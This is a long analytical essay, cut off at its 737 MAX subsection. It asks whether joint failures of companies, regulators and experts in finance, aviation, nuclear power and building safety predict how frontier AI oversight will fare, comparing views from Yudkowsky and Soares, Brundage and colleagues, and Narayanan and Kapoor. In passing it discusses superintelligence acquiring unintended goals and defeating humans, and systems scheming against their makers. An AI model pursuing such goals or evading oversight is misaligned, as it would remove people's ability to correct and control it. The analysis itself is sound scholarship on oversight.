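# Whether past joint failures of regulators, companies and experts tell us how frontier AI oversight will fare

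## The historical pattern and the claim about AI

A joint failure occurs when a company, its regulator and the outside experts who check its work all miss or excuse the same danger. Investigators have documented such failures in finance, aviation, nuclear power and building safety. Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe cite these cases as evidence that the checks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, will also fail together. Critics reply that AI differs too much from aircraft and reactors for their history to predict its future.

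The argument rests mainly on four cases. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled risky home loans into securities, credit-rating agencies gave many of those securities their top grade, and regulators had written the agencies' grades into their own rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had withheld test data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that approved the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the operator and the regulator both knew of estimates that a tsunami could top the site's defences, but both put off acting, and in March 2011 a tsunami did top them. In 2017, a fire in combustible cladding killed 72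 people at Grenfell Tower in west London. A public inquiry found that manufacturers had manipulated tests, two certifying bodies had scrutinised the results too little, and central government had failed for decades to act on what it knew, according to the trade outlet The Construction Index and the security association ASIS International.

The definition covers both missing a danger and excusing one, which means knowing about it and letting the product through anyway. Fukushima was mostly a case of excusing, and the mortgage ratings were largely a case of missing, although historians of the crisis still argue over how much the rating agencies suspected. The distinction matters for remedies because a better test helps people who did not know about a danger but does little if they knew and had reasons to wait.

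### Joint failure and common cause

Failures by one body alone are much more common than joint failures. For example, a company hides a defect, but the regulator finds it and keeps the product off the market. The second check exists because people expect the first to fail sometimes. Even a long list of corporate scandals is therefore weak evidence for the claim about AI unless the regulator and the experts failed in the same cases.

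A disaster that gets past three bodies is a joint failure, in the sense that matters for AI, only if their lapses are connected. Suppose an engineer makes an arithmetic error, a clerk at the regulator misfiles the application, and the outside reviewer happens to know little about the part that later breaks. These lapses are unconnected, so there is no particular reason to expect them to coincide again. In the four cases above, investigators found that one body's lapse contributed to the next or that the same pressure affected all of them.

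Such a connection is usually called a common cause, meaning one underlying fault, like a shared data source or incentive, that disables several safeguards at once. A safeguard here is any check meant to catch a danger before it does harm, whoever runs it. If a manufacturer supplies the test results, and both the regulator and an outside certifier work from those results, a falsified figure defeats all three checks. The regulator and certifier may be honest and careful and still approve the product. To test whether a suspected common cause was the real one, an investigator can ask whether at least one safeguard would have caught the danger without it.

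A small calculation brings out how much this matters. The numbers are invented. Let three safeguards each miss a certain kind of danger one time in ten. If their misses have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all three miss the same danger is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Now let half of each safeguard's misses come from a single fault that all three share. The shared fault strikes with probability 0.05. When it does not strike, each safeguard misses on its own account with probability 0.05/0.95, about 0.053, which keeps its overall record at one miss in ten. The chance that all three miss becomes

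0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about one in twenty.

That is fifty times the earlier figure, even though each safeguard still has a 90 per cent success rate. Someone who studied the three safeguards one by one could not tell whether they shared a fault. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality cuts the risk tenfold if the misses are independent, but the risk stays at about one in twenty if the fourth shares the common fault. This is why people who worry about joint failure take little comfort from the number of bodies that look at a product.

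### Who checks frontier AI

In December 2026, frontier AI is checked by its developers, outside evaluators, auditors and government safety institutes. Developers, the companies that train and release the systems, run their own evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do or tends to do. Outside evaluators test some systems by arrangement with the developer. Auditors, a newer addition, check a developer's safety claims against information that is not public. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The safety institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and a US centre now called CAISSI, which signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind,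 Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). PPC Land reported that a US executive order of June 2026 on early government access to models expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so it gives no agency the power over a new model that the FAA has over a new aircraft.

### The inference in steps

Its proponents seldom write the argument out in full. With the missing steps supplied, it runs like this:

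1. In several well-documented disasters, the company, its regulator and outside experts all missed or excused the same danger.
2. A common cause produced those joint failures: the three bodies shared data, tests, expertise or incentives, and the fault lay in what they shared.
3. The safeguards on frontier AI share data, tests, expertise or incentives in a similar way.
4. No difference between frontier AI and the earlier industries stops the common cause from having the same effect.
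5. Therefore AI's safeguards will fail together.

The first premise is well documented, and few people dispute it. The second needs more care, because "common cause" may stand for a different fault in each disaster. A rating agency's flawed model of house prices, for example, is a different fault from a manufacturer's rigged fire test. If the four cases have four causes, the third premise has to hold for at least one specific cause, and a general likeness between AI and "industries that went wrong" is not enough.

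Most of the current disagreement concerns the third and fourth premises, which are claims about AI that nobody can settle by studying aviation or finance alone. Even if all four premises are true, they most naturally support the conclusion that AI's safeguards *can* fail together, or that they are at more risk of it than their number suggests. This is weaker than the conclusion that they *will* fail together, because a common cause may be present in a system for years without taking effect. For example, the FAA approved many aircraft under arrangements much like those that let the 737 MAX through, and most of those aircraft flew safely.

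The conclusion also covers only what happens if a serious danger arises, and gives no reason to think that one will. A person could accept every step of the argument and still think the systems are harmless, just as a town with a broken fire alarm may never have a fire. People who expect disaster rely on separate arguments for the danger itself, and use the historical cases to answer the objection that somebody would catch it in time.

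### Possibility, mechanism and rate

Transfer means treating what happened in one field as evidence about another. Much of the confusion over the historical cases comes from not specifying what is supposed to transfer.

The most modest lesson we could draw is that joint failure is possible. The four cases prove that a company, a regulator and qualified outsiders can all let the same danger pass, even in rich countries with functioning courts and a free press, though one clear case would be enough. To apply this to AI, we need only assume that the people and organisations checking it are also fallible and not wholly independent of one another. The lesson is still useful because it rules out the assumption that so many clever people could not all be wrong at once.

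A claim about mechanism is stronger, because it holds only if the particular process behind a past joint failure is also at work in AI. Suppose the past failure happened because the regulator needed data that only the company held, and the company stood to lose by handing it over. The same mechanism exists in AI only if a checker needs data that only the developer has, and the developer has a reason to withhold it. The industries may differ in every other way. The advantage of knowing the mechanism is that it shows which part of the arrangement to repair.

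The rate of joint failure is the hardest thing to carry over from older industries to AI. To calculate it, a researcher would have to count the serious dangers that came before regulators, companies and experts, and then count how many all three let through. Applying that rate to AI would also require grounds for thinking that AI's dangers are about as hard to spot, and that its checkers are about as good and about as dependent on one another. A handful of famous disasters doesn't provide those counts or show that AI is similar in these ways.

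In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha lists standard guidelines for arguments by analogy, including that a weaker conclusion makes an analogy more plausible. Bartha also distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". It can mean that an idea passes an initial screening and deserves investigation, or that it has some definite degree of probability, and there is no easy way to convert one into the other. The distinction affects how we judge Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Reid observed that the planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on their axes, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive, given how modest its conclusion was. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected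 it because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter.

The same two verdicts apply to the AI argument. As a case for taking joint failure seriously and looking for it, it is about as modest as Reid's. But its fifth line, that the safeguards *will* fail together, is an extreme claim about how often joint failure happens.

### When a resemblance counts

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's 2010 book of that name, Easwaran points out that arguments from analogy are weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. Frontier AI is such a field, so it helps to have some way of telling a good analogy from a bad one.

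In its bare form, the argument is that a source (say, aircraft certification) resembles a target (AI oversight) in certain known respects and has some further feature (joint failure), so the target has it too. Good and bad arguments fit this form equally well. Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article rejects the idea that each resemblance strengthens the argument and each difference weakens it, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that congruent line segments do, because the resemblance, though real, has nothing to do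 with why swans flock.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a remedy in 1966. She distinguished the horizontal relations in an analogy, which are the likenesses between source and target, from the vertical relations, which link the features within each. She held that a sound argument needs causal vertical relations, meaning that the known likenesses helped produce the further feature in the source. There must also be no known essential difference between source and target, meaning one that affects those causes. Bartha's two conditions are a little looser. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. In comparisons between past joint failures and AI oversight, a resemblance therefore counts only if it is part of what caused the failure, and a difference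 counts only if it blocks that cause.

Bartha also cites an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a snail in the bottle, because the customer had had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Ginger beer and lifts have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the injured person had to rely on someone else's care. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, who had been able to inspect it and knew about the defects. This difference outweighed all the similarities between the crane and the lift, because it broke the link between the maker's carelessness and the injury.

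In both the 737 MAX and frontier AI, the dangerous part is software, but this similarity adds nothing to the argument because the joint failure did not depend on the faulty part being software. The FAA could have missed the same weakness in a mechanical device if the same test data had been kept from the regulator.

Boeing held test results that the FAA did not have, and this was part of the cause of the failure. If those who check AI depend in the same way on what a developer chooses to show them, the resemblance counts, and the next question is whether any difference between the two cases would prevent the same failure. Physical differences between AI and aircraft are irrelevant here. It might matter, though, that an AI developer can give outsiders a complete working copy of its product at little cost, which no aircraft maker can do. This would help only where outsiders actually get such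 a copy and test it on their own terms, because then they no longer depend on the developer's account of it.

Making one case more similar to another can make it less likely to turn out the same way. The astrobiologist Christopher McKay cited microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer planet was probably the better home for life because cold hinders it. Likewise, if AI developers copied airlines' practice of reporting near misses, AI would become more like aviation, but a joint failure would become less likely.

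Bartha considers Hesse's insistence on causes "arguably too restrictive", and the main counterexample is strong. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, from the colour of its light to its sulphurous smell, and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, yet his guess was good. The example does little to support the argument about AI, where asking for a cause is safer. Franklin had twelve similarities that anyone could verify, and he called for an experiment to test his guess. AI oversight has fewer and looser similarities to its predecessors, and the corresponding test would be whether a disaster happens.

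### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Scholars have already compared AI at length with nuclear technology, one of the industries on the list. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups, covering early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works report large differences between the two technologies. AI is intangible and advances faster, private firms lead its development, outsiders have great trouble verifying what anyone is doing with it, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about its risks that followed Hiroshima.

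Hatz rejects the argument, often made by critics, that such differences invalidate the comparison, because most scholarly uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, widen the range of proposals that people will discuss, and draw lessons about what not to do. These uses require some similarity between the two fields, but much less than copying a policy from one to the other would.

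A warning from another field can hold for AI if just one way of going wrong is present, while a copied policy works only if every condition it relies on is present. Two of the review's examples show the difference. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The warning for AI is that rivals will distrust any scheme that freezes one country's lead, and it applies because AI has both rivals and a lead. Copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors keep track of nuclear material, is harder because inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium.

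Hatz's reasoning partly supports the people who cite past joint failures. It implies that, because they are issuing a warning, they do not have to show that a language model is like a reactor. But this applies only to warnings about what could happen and how, not to the forecast in the fifth line of the argument. The review is also a study of how scholars reason, and was not designed to measure how often their lessons turned out to be right. Hatz reports that some of these scholars complain that nuclear history is a sample of one, with no way to see how events would have gone otherwise.

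The works on domestic safety regulation come closest to the subject of joint failure. They draw on nuclear power, aviation and finance for proven ways to keep AI safe, with the FAA as one possible blueprint for an AI regulator, and Hatz describes this part of the literature as "quite optimistic". But the joint failures behind Fukushima, the 737 MAX and the mortgage ratings happened in those same industries, and other writers cite the same institutions as warnings. Both views can be right, since an agency may prevent many accidents and still take part in one joint failure. Which record is more relevant to AI depends on whether AI shares the causes of the agency's successes or those of its failure.

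## Three views on whether the pattern carries over

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AI shares the causes of those earlier failures. Some think it does, and that AI is a worse case than any earlier industry. Others see the same causes but think people can fix them in time. A more sceptical group expects AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation to work, as it eventually did with steamboats and meatpacking.

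### Yudkowsky and Soares: a worse case

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They expect that any superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone on Earth if its makers used anything like current methods. Part of chapter 12, *I Don’t Want to Be Alarmist*, covers how engineers and policymakers talk about the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares continue the discussion in online resources.

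*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) reports that policymakers in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people at the companies say regulation will fix the problem. Its main example from the industry is Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. It finds the same reliance on others in political talk of winning the AI race, since nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless engineers solve the technical problems first. It allows for a more innocent reading, in which politicians only have better chatbots in mind. It cites an AI policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies' own statements that they were working on superintelligence.

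This is a different route to joint failure from a shared data source or a falsified test, because each body relaxes on account of the other. Some invented numbers show how much harm that could do. Suppose a company and a regulator would each miss a danger one time in ten if they thought nobody else was checking, but four times in ten if they thought the other would catch it. The chance that both miss it is then

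0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six,

even if their misses are otherwise unconnected. One careful body working alone would have missed it only one time in ten, so the second check has made everybody less safe.

The evidence that this is happening in AI is what two campaigners heard in meetings up to the summer of 2025. This is weaker evidence than a survey, and officials may tell campaigners reassuring things they don't fully believe. Since then, a US government centre has signed agreements to test models before release, and six developers have promised to hire auditors. These steps count against the claim that everyone is simply waiting. They don't rule out mutual reliance, because a developer could treat a government test as clearance, and legislators could treat a promised audit as a reason not to legislate.

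Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is a worse case, mainly because nobody would be left to learn from a failure with superintelligence. In the online resource *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they list inventors and scientists who harmed themselves with their own work. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice later developed better precautions. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Given this record, they don't find it odd that people would build a technology that may kill them too.

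They also argue that the AI industry has become used to risks that other engineers would refuse. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while some AI executives publicly put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 per cent or more and carry on. If they are right, a joint failure in AI would look more like Fukushima, where people knew of the danger and excused it, than like a failure to notice the danger.

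One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples partly works against them. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Researchers had studied the subject extensively, but according to the health-law scholars whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was very good by the standards of medicine. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths by a factor of a hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to show that a whole profession can tolerate needless deaths, but it also shows that a profession can correct itself with simple measures. Anaesthetists could do so because patients died one at a time over many years. The example would be fairly encouraging without the claim that AI allows no second try.

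The argument for that claim is that tests on weak systems don't carry over to strong ones. A method that works on an AI too weak to kill its testers may fail on one that could kill everyone, because the two operate under different conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) replies that they never make clear why the two cases should differ so sharply. Kraus guesses that they have in mind a threshold like the one between chimpanzee and human intelligence. If abilities grow more gradually than that, engineers could learn something useful about each generation of systems from the one before it.

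### How much of their confidence rests on history

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a general account of why institutions fail, Yudkowsky asks when an individual can expect to spot an error that a whole system has left in place. He sorts the causes of such errors into three kinds. First, the people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it. Second, the people who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know. The third and most important cause is a bad equilibrium, which leaves everyone worse off than they could be but which nobody can improve by changing their own behaviour alone.

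Yudkowsky's opening example, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth by creating too little money. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy did better. Outsiders who saw the mistake could not profit from it because share prices already reflected it. He contrasts this with the short-term pricing of large companies' shares, where thousands of traders look for errors, anyone who finds one profits by correcting it, and no central body can veto the correction. He trusts the market's prices over his own judgement, but he saw little reason to defer to the bank.

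By this reasoning, a danger from AI would be hard to correct. An outside evaluator who finds a fault usually has no power to stop a release, and an investor who correctly foresaw human extinction could not profit from being right. However, the Bank of Japan was not a joint failure in the sense used here, because outside experts and politicians had noticed the problem. Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy, and the government had put pressure on it. The error also did not last. A new prime minister campaigned on monetary policy, and under a new governor the bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky takes the growth that followed as support for the critics, although one episode of growth can have many causes.

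The same book also warns against assuming that institutions always fail. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that "Sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong" and that people who go looking for broken systems will find them whether or not they are there. He considers the theory that babies died of liver damage in US hospitals because their parents didn't care enough to demand better treatment. If this were true, few parents would have gone to great lengths to save their children, but some drove for hours every month to get Omegaven, a medicine that was illegal to sell across state lines, from a hospital in Boston. The real explanation had to lie elsewhere in the system. In the last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he adds that people can re-engineer some incentive structures and work around others. So under Yudkowsky's general theory, past failures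 are not enough to conclude that AI oversight will fail. We also need to examine who could correct an error in AI and what they would gain by it.

The 2025 book uses history more narrowly, and its case that superintelligence would be deadly is technical. Engineers produce a modern AI by letting an algorithm adjust billions of numbers, called weights, and cannot tell from the weights how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also gives it goals, that these will probably differ from the ones its makers intended, and that humans would lose a conflict with it. They think alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, is far beyond present knowledge. As Kraus recounts, they compare it with older engineering problems. Faults in a space probe may only show up after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators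 can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker. These comparisons concern the difficulty of the engineering, not joint failures by companies, regulators and experts.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the stories of reckless inventors to answer a different question, which is why anyone would build something so dangerous. Even there, they treat the details as optional and write that it doesn't matter how AI executives excuse their actions. Without the historical cases, their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone would be just as strong, but they would lose some of the support for their forecast that somebody will build it and nobody will stop them. The historical cases alone warn only that checks can fail, which is no reason to expect extinction. Most of their confidence in catastrophe therefore rests on the technical argument. Readers who reject that argument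 have no reason to become nearly certain of disaster because of Boeing or Fukushima. Evidence that AI evaluators are more careful than the FAA was will do little to reassure those who accept it.

### Brundage and colleagues: faults that people can repair

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from more than twenty organisations, cites many of the same disasters in a proposal for preventing another. It proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. It draws on finance, aviation, product testing and other fields for rules that would make such audits trustworthy, and treats those fields' failures as guides to what can go wrong.

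They point to the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from advising it. Andersen therefore had a reason to keep Enron happy, and it sometimes judged work that it had helped to design. They also cite Wirecard, a German payments company, as an example of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. To avoid similar problems, they recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait for a period before moving between developers and auditors. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying for audits, to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

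Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX case that auditors must be true outsiders who can choose their own tests, and that staff who report problems need protection. By their account, Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, partly through employees whose job was to represent the FAA. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

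The paper also has an answer to the problem of a common cause. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, partly because this would spread oversight across institutions with "different incentives, expertise, and failure modes". A fault that disables a government institute might then leave a private auditor unaffected. Whether this works depends on how different the institutions are. If every auditor needs the goodwill of the same few developers for access or fees, as Brundage and colleagues say many evaluators do now, they share a weakness, however many there are.

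Past reforms have had mixed results. After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which set up a public body to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that its inspectors have repeatedly found lax, box-ticking work, and that audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. After the fatal 737 MAX crashes, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. These cases support the claim that people can work out what went wrong and change it, but give less support to the hope that the changes will be complete or come before the harm.

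Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, noting that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. US law began to require approval of medicines before sale after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and legislators added a test of effectiveness after the thalidomide disaster of 1957–1961. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, but the rules became much stricter after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

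The aviation example offers a way to get strong checks without waiting for a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues think a similar commercial motive exists in AI. Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk, and cautious businesses and government agencies hesitate to buy systems whose safety they can't judge. A credible audit would help developers persuade both groups. This motive is probably strongest for everyday failures that hurt paying customers, such as false medical advice or leaked data. It is weaker for a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted pandemic, which would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Unlike airline passengers, they couldn't avoid the risk by choosing not to buy.

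Voluntary promises have also weakened, as a researcher who helped propose one kind acknowledged in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026). Under a responsible scaling policy, a company was supposed to test its models for dangerous abilities and halt development if it found them. The researcher now thinks that promises each company makes on its own are unlikely to hold. Most companies adopted looser versions than Anthropic, which pioneered the policy, and Anthropic later relaxed its own. Even so, the researcher answers no to the title's question. If this account is right, repair will need rules that bind all the leading developers, and the auditing pledges of 2026 do not bind them all.

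Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these design rules and still expect disaster, because they believe nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. An auditor can check whether a developer has followed a standard, and Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful standards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no existing standard would make a superintelligence safe, and an honest auditor could only report that. The report might still do a lot of good if someone had the power to act on it.

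### Narayanan and Kapoor: an ordinary problem with ordinary remedies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the situation is so unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They accept that companies neglect safety when they compete, and call such races to the bottom extremely common, listing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples.

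Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the companies did not bear the full cost of accidents, and that customers and workers found it hard to judge safety for themselves. Regulators changed this through inspections, standards, liability for damage and labelling. The races ended once carelessness became expensive for the companies. So they accept that the mechanism carries over to AI, but they think the remedy does too.

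The remedy takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly enough to provide it. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots. They give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, whose makers needed more than two decades to improve them because each round of road testing had to stay small enough to be safe.

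In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, testing failed as a safeguard. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave away part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why cautious organisations adopt complex models slowly. But hospitals did adopt this one, after Epic's tests failed to reveal the fault. Using the tool in hospitals exposed the fault, and slow adoption limited the damage.

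Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars as a recent example of regulation that worked. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Federal, state and local bodies shared the oversight, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour this arrangement for AI generally. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want to avoid depending on a single institution. They likewise oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, because a weakness in one widely used model would affect everything built on it. The dominance of Microsoft Windows similarly allowed worms to spread across the world's computers in the 2000s. Yudkowsky and Soares draw almost the opposite policy lesson and want an international ban on research that could lead to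 superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor name several exceptions to their optimism. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a particular product than after a car crash. They accept that regulators could arrive too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, though they had seen no example of this when they wrote.

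Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where developers are the first to use their own systems. Developers already use their systems to help build the next ones, and no regulator has to approve that use, as one does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about when AI becomes dangerous, so agreeing on the history of steamboats would not settle their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risk comes mainly from deploying AI in the world, and that an unreliable system would fail in minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with major ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could be lethal before its developer releases it, in which case slow adoption by hospitals and banks would protect nobody.

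### Worried writers who expect some adaptation

Some people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is an early and influential example. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an essay by Yudkowsky, he agreed with much of the case against institutions. He wrote that even if everyone accepted that AI was dangerous, there was a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, but the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

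Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn in advance. He accepted that they must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could still learn from earlier failures. For example, researchers can build small models of the ways alignment goes wrong, and can hold their understanding of AI systems to standards they cannot yet meet. But companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

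Christiano also responded to disjunctive arguments for disaster, in which any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. He pointed out that several different things could go right too, and that any one of them might be enough to prevent it. This is a useful correction to lists of everything that might go wrong, but it only helps if these hopes don't all depend on the same thing. If each of them requires developers to slow down when they find a problem, for instance, one strong commercial incentive could defeat them all.

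Kraus puts more faith in public reaction, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of sometimes assuming that society will "sleepwalk into superintelligence". Their book tells a story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible, and expects job losses, scams and other visible disruptions to alarm the public and push governments to act well before AI becomes that capable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks that claim is too sweeping to settle in passing.

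Developers now run safety evaluations, and government institutes test some models before release, so the world is already more alert than in the story. But much of this testing is voluntary, and Kraus's hope depends on public alarm turning into rules that developers must follow.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, takes a middle position. The researcher expects AI to turn out well, and to see some warning signs if systems begin to scheme against their makers. If things go badly, the researcher thinks the most likely cause is a combination of problems, much as several pressures and one trigger produced the First World War. In one imagined sequence, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models to official use, and a secret arms race with China follows. Each response makes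 sense to the people who choose it, but together they remove the outside scrutiny that might have prevented the disaster.

The researcher contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and worries that AI may be more like climate change because its dangers are diffuse and politically contested. Christiano had drawn a gloomier lesson from the pandemic. The two judgements are compatible, since governments can act quickly and still act badly. But a single historical case can settle little until people agree on what it is an example of.

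### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much outsiders could learn if developers gave them more access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer, and they see deeper access as a large part of the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect less from deeper access because even the developers can't tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor place more of the responsibility on the organisations that use AI. A bank, for instance, doesn't need the developer's permission to monitor its own system and limit what the system may do.

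None of them puts much trust in the standard tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, and that the benchmark may not measure what people think it measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the second complaint, but they worry that tests make AI look more useful than it is. They say GPT-4's high score on the bar exam reveals very little about whether it can practise law. A developer, an evaluator and a regulator who all rely on the same scores could therefore be wrong together in either direction.

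They also disagree about who has the expertise to judge AI. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and want private auditors to do most of the auditing. Narayanan and Kapoor look to existing regulators, who may know little about how a model works but a lot about cars or medical devices. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody yet has the knowledge a regulator would need.

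They also disagree about what AI's short record of use shows. Narayanan and Kapoor think each cautious use adds to the evidence about what is safe, while Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weak systems provides little evidence about dangerous ones. They interpret the early attention to catastrophe differently as well. Kraus expects public concern to produce better rules, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that several founders of AI companies warned of extinction and then built the companies anyway.

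Finally, the writers choose different historical examples. Yudkowsky and Soares describe inventors who poisoned themselves or blew themselves up, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe industries that regulators made safer. Neither pair drew a representative sample. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI risk has a useful reference class, a set of similar past events from which to estimate a probability. But they expect AI to follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They can hold both positions as long as they use history only to identify patterns, not to estimate probabilities.

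## Testing that depends on the company being tested

A company's control over the tests of its own product is among the easiest causes of past joint failures to trace. The company may run the test itself, supply the specimen, decide which results outsiders see, or choose and pay the outsider who checks them. Official inquiries found several of these forms of control behind the 737 MAX crashes and the Grenfell Tower fire. In India, economists took some of this control away from polluting factories and measured the effect.

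### The 737 MAX

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme allowed some Boeing employees, whom the agency called authorised representatives, to confirm that the company's designs met FAA rules.

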